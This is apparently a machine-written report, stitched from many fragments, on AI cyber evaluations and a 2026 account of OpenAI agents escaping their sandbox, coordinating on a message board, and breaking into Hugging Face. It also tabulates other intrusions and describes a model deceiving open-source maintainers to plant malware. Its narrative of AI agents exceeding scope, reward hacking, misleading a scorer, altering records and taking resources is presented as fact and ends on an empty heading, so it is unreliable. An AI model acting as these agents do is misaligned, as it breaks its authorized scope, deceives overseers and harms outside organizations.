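GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 that it finished, and an unrelated infrastructure fault cut a twelfth short. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. These results are much less likely to reflect luck than the scores on The Last Ones, since a model that succeeded 75% of the time would have only about a 3% chance of succeeding 12 times in a row.

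Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes. The agents formed theories about how the protected services worked, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour on its earlier ranges, and it suggests that models can do more than follow attack instructions they have read.

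The test was easier than AISI intended because a mistake in the network's configuration let the agents reach protected internal services from the start. They should first have had to take over machines on the outer edge. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* quotes AISI describing this as a position of "assumed compromise". AISI plans to test agents starting both outside and inside the network in the next version. The current result is good evidence of what the models can do inside a network, but much weaker evidence that they could have got in.

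Several other conditions helped the agents. AISI had turned off a Windows security feature that did not work well in the simulation, and the machines lacked security updates from September 2026 onward. The network had automated protection but no security team, so nobody investigated suspicious activity or disconnected the agents. Zero Energy avoids one of the main objections to The Last Ones, that its route was planted, but only partly avoids the objection about defenders.

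### Flaws in live systems and OpenAI's Critical level

Models have also found weaknesses that were not planted for a test. In July 2026, AISI's engineers described an exercise in which they had several models look for weaknesses in a copy of their own research platform, with the same defences and detection systems as the live version. AISI reported that every model found problems worth fixing, and that the work included combining separate techniques into multi-step attacks. Many of the problems were configuration mistakes rather than flaws in a widely used product, but an intruder can exploit either.

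OpenAI's agents went further the same month, when they used a zero-day to escape their sandbox on the way to Hugging Face. They had to discover the flaw as well as exploit it on a real system, which ExploitBench does not test.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a policy for handling dangerous capabilities, defines two levels of cyber skill, High and Critical. Under the April 2025 version, a model reaches Critical if it can find and develop working zero-day exploits of all severities in many well-protected, critical real-world systems without human help. It also reaches Critical if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack from start to finish against well-protected targets, given only a high-level goal.

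On 1 September 2026, OpenAI named GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the Critical level. OpenAI wrote the definition, ran the assessment and made the judgment itself. Its commercial interest doesn't clearly favor either result, because the label can bring restrictions and criticism but can also help advertise how powerful the model is.

Zero Energy is a partial outside check. Astra received only a goal, worked out its own route through a hardened network, and succeeded in every run it finished. This fits the second definition fairly well, except that the network was a simulation with a faulty starting point and no security team. The result is much weaker evidence about the first definition, which concerns many critical real-world systems.

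### Attacks that people directed

Criminals and spies have used AI agents to attack real organizations, which tests the agents' skill under conditions that a laboratory can't fully reproduce. Because people ordered these attacks, they are evidence of skill but not of whether an agent would choose to hack on its own.

In November 2025, Anthropic reported an espionage campaign by a group it judged to be sponsored by the Chinese state. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, against about 30 organizations and broke into a few of them. Booz Allen, a US government contractor that sells cyber security services, describes the campaign as "conducted almost entirely by AI". AI did almost all of the work as measured in hours, but the description is less accurate for the operation as a whole.

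| What people did | What the agents did |
|---|---|
| Chose the organizations to attack | Scouted the targets' systems |
| Built the framework that ran the agents and connected them to hacking tools | Found vulnerabilities and wrote code to exploit them |
| Misled Claude into treating the work as legitimate security testing | Collected credentials and used them to reach further systems |
| Approved the main steps, including the move to active attack and the removal of data | Extracted data and sorted it by value |

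Anthropic estimated that the agents carried out 80% to 90% of the tactical work, and that people stepped in at perhaps four to six important points in each campaign. It also reported that Claude sometimes exaggerated its findings and claimed to have credentials that didn't work, so the operators had to check its results. Anthropic saw the activity on its own service, so its evidence is unusually direct, but outsiders can't inspect most of it. The campaign shows that agents could do much of a real intrusion in 2025 with an experienced team behind them, but not that they could have planned and completed one alone.

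A year later, such attacks had become more common. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported a marked rise since September 2026 in incidents involving what it calls agentic offensive frameworks, programs that connect AI models to ordinary hacking tools. According to IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears*, these programs plan steps, examine the results and adjust their next attempt. Some of the incidents shut down services or gave attackers a foothold.

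The NCSC found that the attackers exploited old weaknesses and gained no ability that ordinary attackers lacked. The frameworks made attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent. This is weaker evidence of advanced skill than Zero Energy, but it shows that agents can already exploit real, internet-facing systems when people set them up to do so.

A cyberattack disrupted services at the UK's Department for Work and Pensions in late November 2026, and Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee that AI tools appeared to have enabled it. The government has not said which tools were used or what they did, so the attack is not yet evidence of what an agent can do.

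### How quickly the skill spreads

The strongest models in these tests are closed-weight. Their developers keep the weights (the numbers that training produces) private, so users can reach the models only through a service the developers control. The developers can watch for misuse, block requests and ban users. But anyone can download an open-weight model, run it privately and remove its safeguards, and the developer can't take it back.

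AISI measured how far open-weight models trail closed ones by finding the earlier closed model that each one matched. On short tasks, GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026, performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 from February, a gap of four months. On The Last Ones, it got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5 from November 2025, a gap of nearly seven months. For open-weight models released between January and September 2025, AISI had found gaps of six to ten months.

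The longer gap on the range may mean that open-weight models are worse at sustaining a long attack than at solving separate problems. DeepSeek V4-Pro, for example, matched a five-month-old leading model on the short tasks, but on The Last Ones it fell below Claude Sonnet 4.5, a seven-month-old model that had not been a leader. AISI treats the longer gap as weaker evidence because it comes from only a few ranges. It's also impossible to tell just from where a model stalls whether it lacked the hacking skill for the next step or lost track of the attack.

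A gap measured against older models may not hold for the jump that Mythos Preview made. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, offers an early test, and its results suggest that the gap varies widely between skills. The model completed The Last Ones once in ten attempts, about three months after Mythos Preview first did so. It averaged 17 steps, close to Opus 4.6's 16, which suggests a gap of about five months. But on ExploitBench, it did not reach the final stage for any of the 41 flaws, while the leading models did so for about half.

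Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, expects open-weight models to have skills comparable to Astra's during 2027, based on their lag of four to six months behind the leading models. The prediction depends on open-weight developers repeating the latest advances as quickly as earlier ones, and Kimi K3's exploit results are some reason to doubt that they can.

Open-weight models are also cheaper to run. A full-length attempt at The Last Ones cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Their safeguards did little in testing. DeepSeek V4-Pro refused some tasks, but AISI got past these refusals just by asking again. CAISI reports that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks.

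The spread of open-weight models affects the risk from agents that hack on their own initiative, as well as from people who order attacks. When an agent runs on a developer's service, the developer may be able to notice an intrusion and stop it. A business that runs an open-weight agent on its own computers has to do that monitoring itself.

### Whether test scores overstate success against defended targets

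NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) accompanied the Zero Energy results. Haigh warned that the results do not prove that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organization. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* also quotes him as saying that they provide no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team.

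A security team could make a large difference because a long attack gives it time to act. Suppose, for illustration, that the team has a 10% chance each hour of noticing the agent and shutting it out. An attack lasting 42.6 hours, GPT-6 Astra's median, would then escape detection only about 1% of the time. The chance of escaping rises to 20% at GPT-6.2 Astra's median of 15.4 hours, and to 57% at the fastest run's time. An agent that tried to stay hidden might change these odds by working more slowly and attracting less attention. Still, a model with a perfect score on an unwatched network could often fail on a watched one, and faster models would fail less often.

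Scores can also be too high if a model cheats. AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, so testers have to confirm that a high score reflects the skill they meant to measure.

The tests may also understate what models can do. AISI's agents used simple harnesses and limited budgets, and they were still making progress on The Last Ones when they reached the limit of 100 million tokens. Help Net Security notes that better supporting software or a human guide could have improved the results on Zero Energy.

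Many real targets are also easier to break into than the ranges. Haigh said Zero Energy may be more secure than many live company networks, and he thought it possible, "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some share of UK business networks on their own. The NCSC's annual report for the year to August 2026 supports the point that security is often weak. In ITPro's *'AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had'*, the agency's chief executive, Richard Horne, blames years of neglected technology and a failure to set up basic protections. The report found that 88% of incidents at large organizations began in one of four familiar ways, including deceptive messages and the misuse of valid accounts.

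The objection is therefore strong only for networks with an alert security team, and many networks don't have one. People who direct attacks can search for those networks. A successful run on Zero Energy cost $168, so an attacker could afford to fail against most targets and move on. An agent that hacks to finish a task usually can't choose its target, because it has to get past whatever is blocking the task. That might be a well-monitored network or a booking system that never checks who owns a reservation.

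The tests also differ from ordinary use in their safeguards and token budgets. AISI turned off the cyber safeguards on the closed models it tested, and GPT-6.2 Astra used 73.1 million tokens in its median run on Zero Energy. An agent doing office work would normally have its safeguards on and might have a much smaller token budget. These limits make a long, sophisticated intrusion less likely during routine work, but they offer little protection when a guessed password or an unprotected access token is enough to get in.

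## The 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents

On 8 May 2026, two months before the attack on Hugging Face, one of OpenAI's agents attempted an intrusion while doing an office task in a training run. It had to complete a spreadsheet that relied on files in Google Drive, which it couldn't open because it had no internet access. To get online, it tried to exploit one of the few things it could reach, an internal service that supplies agents with software packages. The attempt failed. OpenAI writes in its technical report that it had not meant to make the task impossible.

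Another agent in training had to publish a post on a locally hosted social media site and set its "updated" time to a particular date and hour. The site had no option to set this time. The agent explored its environment and found that its browser had more power than the task required, then used the browser to give itself administrator rights and change the time. A third agent had to recreate a software library by testing inputs against a hidden original. It got into the environment that held the original and copied the answer. Both of these agents earned a reward for what they did.

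Nobody had asked these agents to hack anything, and each tried to get around something blocking its task, as the obstacle route predicts. The timestamp case is the most ambiguous, because the instructions required a result that the site couldn't produce, and OpenAI mentions no rule against changing the machine. OpenAI found these examples in a review of millions of runs, so they don't show how common such behaviour was.

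Agents also began asking one another for help. On 12 May, an agent that couldn't reach a protein database left a note in the package service asking others to upload the file. Other agents found such notes and added their own, using the service as a message board. They could do this without an exploit because OpenAI had given them all the same login. A day later, an agent that did have internet access looked for the same file on Hugging Face, with a user's token that had leaked online. By 26 May, agents had exploited the package service to reach the internet, and a team at OpenAI had noticed some of the activity.

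### A hacking test with unsolvable tasks

The July attack grew out of ExploitGym, an 898-task test of hacking skill. Each task gives the agent a target program and names a vulnerability in it. The agent must use that vulnerability to retrieve a flag, secret data that proves the attack worked.

METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, sent three researchers to OpenAI to study the agents' behaviour. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the instructions allowed only the named vulnerability and warned that any other approach would fail. The agents were therefore authorized to attack only one program, and only through that vulnerability.

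A flaw in a program doesn't always give an attacker a way in, so some tasks have no permitted solution. ExploitGym's developers estimate that this is true of 30% to 40% of the targets, according to Wijk and colleagues. OpenAI found that no model had ever produced a correct answer for 198 of the 898 tasks, or 22%. The two figures are hard to reconcile, since even the low end of the developers' estimate would be 269 tasks. The developers' estimate may be too high, or models may have obtained some correct answers without using the required vulnerability.

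Agents had exceeded their scope in this test before July. On 26 June, some gained administrator access to the package service. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day, but on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop. The agents' heavy activity crashed the service on 4 July. OpenAI then discovered the intrusion, rebuilt the service without the weakness the agents had used, and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July.

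### From the sandbox to Hugging Face

The new tests used tens of thousands of agents, which OpenAI meant to keep isolated from one another. Some soon found a new way to exchange messages and a new way to reach the internet.

| Date in July | Stage | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 8–9 | Leaving the sandbox | Agents reached the internet through the package service. Two of them separately gained full control of the virtual machine around their sandbox. |
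| 9 | Gaining a base outside OpenAI | Agents took over an application that a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company, was running. |
| 10 | Collecting credentials | An agent found 14 working Hugging Face user credentials in a public dataset and shared them with the others. |
| 11 | Breaking into Hugging Face | Agents got a server to disclose internal credentials, then ran their own commands on it. They eventually ran code on 41 production workers, the machines that process datasets for Hugging Face's users. |
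| 11–12 | Gaining more powerful access | Agents obtained administrator-level access to one cluster (a group of machines managed together) and started a highly privileged program in another. |
| 12–13 | Taking data | Agents copied private records and four private code repositories. |

The agents went from access to a single worker to administrator-level access in less than 13 hours. Hugging Face locked them out on 13 July and disclosed the breach on 16 July. OpenAI didn't connect the breach to its agents until 20 July, after an alert about activity inside its own systems led staff to stolen Hugging Face credentials.

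Wijk and colleagues estimate that about 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on the main message board, and that about 700 joined the attack. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to collaborate, and did not plan to release. Nearly all the others ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available.

The 700 agents were a small share of the tens of thousands, but most of the others never found the message board. Among the 533 that had been on it for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90% took part. The 533 agents didn't decide independently, because they were copies of two models and could read one another's messages. The internal model's 95% share doesn't show that it was more willing to attack than Sol, because neither investigation reports how many agents OpenAI launched with each model.

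### What the agents wanted from Hugging Face

OpenAI describes the attack as reward hacking, in which the agents tried to cheat by finding or stealing solutions to their tasks. Wijk and colleagues conclude that most of the attackers mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked.

Within hours of setting up the message board, agents had worked out how to derive the correct flag for any task. They had also read the published ExploitGym paper, which led them to believe that the scorer would check whether they had used the required vulnerability. OpenAI had not implemented this check, so an agent could have earned full marks just by submitting its flag. Instead, agents looked for ways to mislead the scorer about how they had obtained their answers, and some altered parts of the records that investigators later read. The agents hoped that Hugging Face held records of earlier attempts, or even part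 of the scorer.

Wijk and colleagues had AI agents classify the written reasoning of 100 attackers that joined during the busiest hour. Each could have several reasons.

| Apparent reason for joining | Agents, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| To get information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| To find solutions or records of other attempts | 89 |
| To obtain shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
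| To explore in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| To carry out an assignment from another agent | 25 |
| To reset the target program | 25 |
| To help other agents | 21 |

At least 86 of the 100 must have had both of the top two reasons. When the AI agents had to choose one main reason, they chose the scorer for about 60% of attackers and solutions or records for about 30%. Wijk and colleagues had no time to check these labels carefully, and they note that an agent could want the records for either purpose.

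Better support for their view is that an agent that can already derive its flag doesn't need an answer key. A stolen solution could still show it how to use the required vulnerability, but an impossible task has no solution to steal, and many of the agents were already confident that theirs was impossible. OpenAI's description probably fits some of the attackers, but it doesn't explain why they kept going after they had the answers.

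On either account, breaking into Hugging Face was a means of getting a passing score. The agents mistakenly believed that the scorer would fail them for using a forbidden method. This should have discouraged them, but they treated the expected check as another obstacle, as an agent would if it cared about the penalty and not about the rule. Their behavior supports the explanation that agents hack by reasoning from a goal, because agents with a fixed habit of grabbing the answer would have submitted the flag and stopped.

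One agent's reasoning looks much like the expected-value calculation in the worked example. It had planned a risky experiment to learn about the scorer, but dropped the plan after estimating that the experiment had less than a 5% chance of helping and perhaps more than a 20% chance of ruining its task. Its calculation included the risk to its own score but not whether the experiment was authorized.

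Some evidence also points to the resource route. Two-thirds of the attackers in the sample wanted shared infrastructure or credentials, and many had no clear idea how Hugging Face would help them. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model found key material that earlier agents had gathered and left in the package service. They used it to regain administrator access, then gained control of part of OpenAI's cloud systems. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening*, which appeared before the full reports, classifies the original attack as "unauthorized resource acquisition". That reasonably describes the agents' conduct, but nearly all the attackers in the sample also had a use in mind for what they might find. The evidence doesn't show them seeking power for its own sake or for some distant purpose.

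### What the agents knew about their scope

When the attack became public, Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) reported on outsiders' demands to know how the agents had justified it to themselves. In its reasoning, one agent wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another acknowledged that attacking outside infrastructure exceeded its intended scope, then decided to continue because "task impossible, peers doing it".

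Wijk and colleagues had AI agents look for such statements in samples of 10 to 30 transcripts. They found that agents often recognized their own or others' actions as unintended, and found no case in which an agent concluded that attacking Hugging Face was part of the task. Many of these were therefore knowing intrusions by the definition used earlier, unlike Anthropic's incidents, which mostly involved mistakes about scope. The finding also counts against the suggestion that OpenAI's models may not have regarded their search as cheating. The samples are too small to show what proportion of the 700 attackers recognized that their actions were unintended.

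Agents also sent one another requests and orders. One agent coordinated much of the early work on the scorer and, while it was active, sent about 10% of assignments on the message board. Of 30 randomly sampled agents, 9 had received work from it, sometimes through other agents. Recruiters looked for agents with little time left and pressed them to run experiments that could ruin the recruits' own tasks, and one recruit reasoned, "We should obey collective."

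An agent that obeys such a message is partly following an order, so its participation is weaker evidence that it would choose to hack on its own. This doesn't apply to the agents that first broke out, or to those that found and shared the credentials. Every instruction to attack Hugging Face came from another agent, not from a person.

A few agents held back. One saw signs of the attack, called it malicious and decided to stay out of it. Another realized that a stolen key would let it reboot or delete Hugging Face's machines and chose not to, but it kept using other stolen credentials. A third had gained access to an email account and asked the group whether it should write to the owner of a private dataset. Another agent vetoed the email as social engineering (manipulating people to get access), and the third agent complied. The agent that objected went by the same name as the one that had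 found the Hugging Face credentials.

These exceptions show that the models had absorbed some limits, as Thorstad would expect, but applied them unevenly. One agent, in the middle of a large break-in, considered it unacceptable to email a stranger. Wijk and colleagues searched all of their roughly 1,300 transcripts and found only three to six agents that considered alerting a person to what was happening, and none did so. Some reasoned that it wasn't their task, and others saw no easy way to report it.

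### Evidence on what caused the attack

In OpenAI's data, the 198 tasks that no model solved made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as one that some model had solved. The classic argument predicts this pattern when the permitted route is blocked, and it matches the experiment in which blocking the official route made shortcuts much more common.

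However, persistent agents with unsolvable tasks also had more time to come across the board, because agents stop once they solve their task. OpenAI didn't compare blocked and solvable tasks with the same working time, so the 47-fold difference reflects both the obstacle and the extra time. All three explanations of hacking (reasoning from a goal, learned habit and imitation) can account for the difference.

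OpenAI also found that participation in the message board rose with the amount of reasoning it allowed the agents to do. Some were allowed far more than its products offer. More reasoning could help an agent work out that an intrusion would serve its goal, but it also gives an agent more time to start one, even if the agent is no more willing. If an agent had a 2% chance of starting to probe its surroundings in each hour of work, to use an invented figure, it would have about a 10% chance of doing so within five hours and an 87% chance within 100. The finding is therefore only weak evidence that agents hack because they reason that it would serve their goals, but it does show that short tests can miss behaviour that appears in long ones.

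The training records provide the best evidence for the learned-habit explanation. OpenAI had models review past reasoning and found that agents increasingly probed and exploited their surroundings during one of the training runs behind the internal model. They did this especially when expected tools were missing or broken, and training sometimes rewarded it. Cheating also increased, although most of it, such as finding answers on public websites, was milder than hacking. These findings are compatible with the OLMo-3 study, whose model had no tools for practising shortcuts.

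OpenAI's records still don't show how much the rewards contributed, because the model was becoming more capable during the same period and OpenAI didn't train a second copy without the rewarded shortcuts. A narrow habit also can't explain everything the agents did in July. OpenAI had closed the route they used in June, and they found a different one within days. They may have learned a general tendency to look for a way around any barrier, and then reasoned about how to get past the one in front of them.

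Training probably also contributed to the agents' cooperation. OpenAI trains its models to work together through an official tool. During training, some learned to use improvised channels when the tool was unavailable. In the run that OpenAI studied, the overall rate of unauthorized communication stayed fairly steady, but serious cases, such as agents sharing data they weren't supposed to, rose sharply.

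A learned tendency to cooperate may explain why agents took risks for strangers. Wijk and colleagues found several agents that sacrificed their own task for the group, which an agent concerned only with its own score has no reason to do. In some cases, the agent had little to lose. One that expected to fail anyway wrote, "Our own utility maybe already near zero." Others planned to leave information that would reach the group only after their own runs had ended, and one described this as altruistic. A tendency to cooperate fits these cases better than the classic picture of an agent pursuing its own goal.

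Imitation is harder to assess. The agents talked about owners, deadlines and vetoes, much as human engineering teams do, and they were already in a hacking exercise, where a model might draw on stories about hackers. Neither investigation compared ExploitGym with an equally difficult test unrelated to hacking. In the spreadsheet case, however, at least one agent attempted an intrusion outside a hacking exercise.

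### How far the two reports can be checked

The outside investigation by Wijk and colleagues was limited to six days on OpenAI's premises and seven agreed questions about events between 26 June and 13 July. It did not examine how training had produced the behaviour, whether OpenAI's safeguards and response were adequate, or the later intrusion into the company's own systems. 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI* describes it as the only independent investigation.

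OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the researchers' report. It withheld some details about how it had trained and used the internal model, and it limited the researchers to 30 direct excerpts from the agents' reasoning. The researchers say that, except where they note otherwise, nothing important to their conclusions is missing. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. They also acknowledge that in some editing decisions they considered the risk of discouraging other companies from inviting investigators in, though they stand by their conclusions.

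A bigger problem is that AI agents did most of the analysis, because many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack. MINT Research's *Agent Risks and Oversight* (2026) notes that the agents doing the analysis repeatedly left out evidence, made mistakes and expressed too much confidence. Wijk and colleagues add that Sol often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was studying, and they can't rule out that it misled them.

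This problem affects some findings more than others. The figure of 1,200 agents comes largely from a simple text search for the message board's address. The researchers also linked 99 of 100 randomly chosen messages to agents in their collection, so they probably didn't miss many participants. The figure of 700 attackers and the breakdown of motives depend on Sol's judgment, and the motives required much more interpretation.

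OpenAI investigated itself, with help from outside advisers such as the security company CrowdStrike. Wijk and colleagues did not see its report before publication or check its claims. The findings about training, which are the main evidence for a learned habit, therefore come from OpenAI alone. Its chart of probing covers only part of one training run. OpenAI has a commercial interest in how the public understands the attack, but it also disclosed unflattering facts, such as its decision to let the test continue in June.

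### Outlier or warning

In August 2026, OpenAI called the attack "an outlier scenario" that resulted from a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistence over long periods, and messages that led agents away from their assignments. The size of the attack was more unusual than the underlying behaviour. The combination may well be rare, and the agents could hardly have attacked on this scale without the message board. But none of the factors is unusual on its own. OpenAI says it is hard to make every training task solvable, it trains models to be persistent because this is useful, and agents had been leaving each other messages since May. The attack also followed the June intrusion in the same test.

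MINT Research notes that OpenAI, in its public account, also calls the episode a "warning shot", meaning an event that reveals a danger before it leads to something much worse.

Ajeya Cotra, one of the three outside investigators, said on the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Inside the OpenAI agent swarm that hacked Hugging Face*, "This might be the clearest warning ..." Speaking for herself and not for METR, she has compared the attack with the publicly known cases of reward hacking from six months earlier, which typically involved a single agent editing a test or opening an answer file. In this attack, more than a thousand agents worked together on ambitious ways to cheat and continued one another's work as individual runs ended. She thinks another jump of this size could lead agents to keep a hidden operation running inside an AI company, which could eventually grow into a takeover. Platformer reported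 that her post and another account of the attack renewed discussion of whether lawmakers should do more to control the pace of AI development.

Cotra's comparison is a good reason to take the cooperation seriously, since few people would have predicted it from earlier incidents. Her forecast is much less certain because it extends a trend from a few cases and assumes that agents will acquire more ambitious aims. In July, the agents were trying to get passing scores. The investigators found only rare and weak signs that agents were trying to hide from people, and the main coordinator of the work on the scorer seemed to stop pursuing Hugging Face when it found nothing relevant to its task. Cotra answers that the agents could easily have concealed more if they had been guarding against human investigators instead of an automated scorer.

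Others were less impressed. *What Makes a Warning Shot?* argues that little about the hack was new and asks why it drew so much attention. In *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, the security expert Marcus Hutchins told Straight Arrow that OpenAI's July disclosure was "a PR announcement first and a mea culpa second". His suspicion about OpenAI's motives is understandable, but he was talking about the first announcement. The account of the attack now rests on much more evidence, including an outside review of the transcripts.

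A stronger objection is that a hacking test with safeguards turned off is weak evidence about ordinary use. The agents were told to hack something, ran without the filters that block dangerous cyber activity, and in some cases had far more time than a customer could give them. Wijk and colleagues think the filters would probably have stopped many of the agents' actions, but they didn't test this.

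After the attack, OpenAI built a test of how often models compromise out-of-scope infrastructure during ExploitGym. It compared the simple instructions it normally uses in research with the production instructions and harness of Codex, its coding agent. In preliminary experiments, the Codex setup could reduce the behaviour to less than 1% of its rate under the research instructions. OpenAI also found that a second model, which reviews risky actions in Codex before they run, would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in the attack runs it checked.

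If the 100-fold drop is real, it supports the objection by suggesting that how often a model hacks depends heavily on its instructions and surroundings. It also fits the earlier experiment in which a reminder to report obstacles reduced shortcuts. But OpenAI changed the instructions and the harness together, so the result doesn't show how much each contributed to the drop. OpenAI also doesn't give the starting rate or name the models it tested. It had shut down the internal model that carried out most of the attack by 25 July, so the result may not apply to that model.

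A large relative drop in the rate of attempted intrusions can also leave many attempts. If, hypothetically, agents attempted an intrusion in 1% of runs with research instructions and 0.01% with production instructions, a million production runs would still include 100 attempts. The real rate in ordinary use could be far lower than in OpenAI's test, because most users don't give their agents impossible hacking tasks.

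The objection is weaker for AI companies' own research. Agents went beyond what they were supposed to do in the spreadsheet and timestamp tasks, even though those weren't hacking tests. OpenAI acknowledges that research runs often lack the safeguards it gives customers, and the attack on Hugging Face showed that such runs can harm outsiders. In August, the company was extending automated monitoring of agents' reasoning to its research and aimed to cover every run in which a model has tools. It says the version deployed by then would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

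## Other unauthorized intrusions and the openings agents were given

After the attack on Hugging Face, several AI companies disclosed other break-ins by their agents, and outside researchers found more by searching public web records. Boston 25 News' *A timeline of developments in AI safety*, an Associated Press chronology, covers many of the main cases. In some, a tester told an agent to hack a practice target and the agent attacked a real one. In others, an agent looking up information tried to force its way past a website's defences, although nobody had mentioned hacking.

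All the cases in the table date from 2026. "Confirmed" means that OpenAI has acknowledged its agents' activity, and "suspected" means that the attribution comes only from outside researchers.

| Case | Assigned task | Obstacle | Opening | Did the agent know it was out of scope? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Gemini, May | Security test | Password protection | Weak passwords; credentials in a public repository | Not known | Entered three companies' systems |
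| Anthropic's models, disclosed 30 July | Retrieve hidden data in a security exercise | Logins and other defences | Internet left on by mistake; weak passwords | Usually not, but one model recognized a real target and continued | Entered three organizations' systems |
| Meta's model, disclosed 5 August | Security test | Not known | Internet left on by mistake; a flaw in an outside service | Not known | Changed a company's internal systems |
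| OpenAI's model in a test by Irregular, reported 29 July (confirmed) | Retrieve hidden data from a fictional target | The site's security | Internet left on by mistake; a basic flaw | No, it mistook a real site for the target | Entered and operated a real website |
| AISI's test, 25–28 July | Break into simulated networks | The agents had not found a way in | Deliberate internet access; filters switched off | Uncertain | 19 unsanctioned actions, with no known harm |
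| University of New Mexico, 25–26 May (OpenAI, confirmed) | Find a photograph | Ordinary requests failed | Web access through a public scanning service | Not known | Seven probes, with no sign of success |
| Data USA, 28 May (OpenAI, confirmed) | Find education data | Requests returned errors | Web access through a public scanning service | Not known | 12 probes, with no sign of success |
| Library and Archives Canada, 28 May and 9 June (developer unknown) | Find old divorce records | Not known | Web access through a public archive | Not known | 13 probes, which apparently failed |
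| US Department of Education, 17 June (OpenAI, suspected) | Find school statistics | Not known | Web access through a public archive | Not known | A crude hacking attempt, which failed |
| Australian Medicare statistics portal, 18 June (OpenAI, confirmed) | Research medicines during training | Not known | Not known | Not known | Reached non-public files |
| Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, 20–21 June (OpenAI, confirmed) | Find pharmaceutical data | Measures against bots | A pre-production server open to the internet | Not known | Downloaded a public file |
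| German wiki, May–July (OpenAI, confirmed) | Answer research questions | A time limit | A wiki that outsiders could edit | Not known | About 13,000 edits in a week |
| FBI crime statistics, disclosed 9 September (OpenAI, suspected) | Find crime data | Limits on automated access | Access keys left in public | Not known | Retrieved public data with other people's keys |

Many entries on what the agent knew are blank because outsiders usually see only the requests it sent, while the developer holds the record of its reasoning.

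### Security tests that reached real targets

Models from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI broke into real systems during tests by Irregular, the security firm that ran the simulated office experiments described earlier.

The OpenAI case is the clearest example of an honest mistake. The model had to find hidden information in a simulated environment, and its instructions ruled out internet access (OpenAI, 2026). But a configuration error had left the internet connected, and the fictional target happened to share its name with a real website. The model got into that site through a basic flaw, then found and used credentials to operate it. A human tester with the same briefing could easily have made the same mistake.

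The other two companies' disclosures describe what their models did but not what the models took their targets to be. Gemini guessed passwords to enter one company and found credentials for two more in a public repository. Meta's model exploited a vulnerability in an outside service and changed another company's internal systems, according to Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue*.

The four companies' cases are not all independent evidence. Irregular's spokesperson said that Meta's case involved the same test environment problem that Anthropic had disclosed a week earlier, so several companies' announcements can describe the same error. The cases show that models from four developers could enter poorly protected systems, sometimes by guessing a password. Tom's Guide contrasts OpenAI, whose agents worked around their restrictions, with the three companies that blamed misconfigured tests.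 That contrast fits the Hugging Face attack, but OpenAI's case with Irregular belongs with the other three companies' cases.

AISI, by contrast, had deliberately connected its agents to the internet so that they could download tools and work under conditions closer to a real attacker's. Between 25 and 28 July, it ran 122 attempts at two hacking challenges and found 19 instances of unsanctioned action on the live internet. The instructions named the simulated networks that the agents were allowed to attack and several systems that were off limits, but they didn't explain what the agents were allowed to do online. AISI thinks this omission may have contributed to the unsanctioned actions.

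*Incident Report* (Willison, 2026) quotes AISI's account of the most serious case. Claude Mythos 5 searched the internet for terms related to its task and found an open-source software project, which it apparently mistook for part of the challenge. It tried for more than a day to get malicious code into the project. It deceived the project's maintainers about who it was and what the code did, and kept trying after someone publicly identified the code as malware.

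AISI could not determine how far the model recognized that it was dealing with real people. Mistaking the project for a target would explain why the model chose it, but the replies should have made the model doubt that it was in a simulation. However, an agent that believes it is in a realistic exercise might expect simulated people to reply. Either way, the model had no clear permission to attack anything outside the named networks.

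OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for two of the 19 instances. In one, it reused an access token that another developer's agent had left in public. In the other, it exposed a server containing attack code to the internet, although the setup didn't work. AISI judged that neither action was necessary to complete the task. Sol therefore hadn't been given an impossible task, though it may not have found the permitted way to complete it.

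AISI's figures also show how much opportunity can affect a rate. At most 19 of its 122 attempts (16%) included an unsanctioned action, since one attempt can include several. Anthropic's rate was about 0.004%. The figures aren't directly comparable, because AISI also counted failed attacks and improper use of outside accounts. Every AISI attempt also had a live internet connection, while most of Anthropic's runs probably had no real target within reach.

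Willison, a software developer, found it "entirely unsurprising" that agents with internet access and no cyber filters attacked real targets. His remark is a reasonable criticism of AISI's precautions. It also assumes that current models will readily go beyond their scope when nothing stops them, which the experiments on propensity try to establish.

### Hacking attempts during ordinary research

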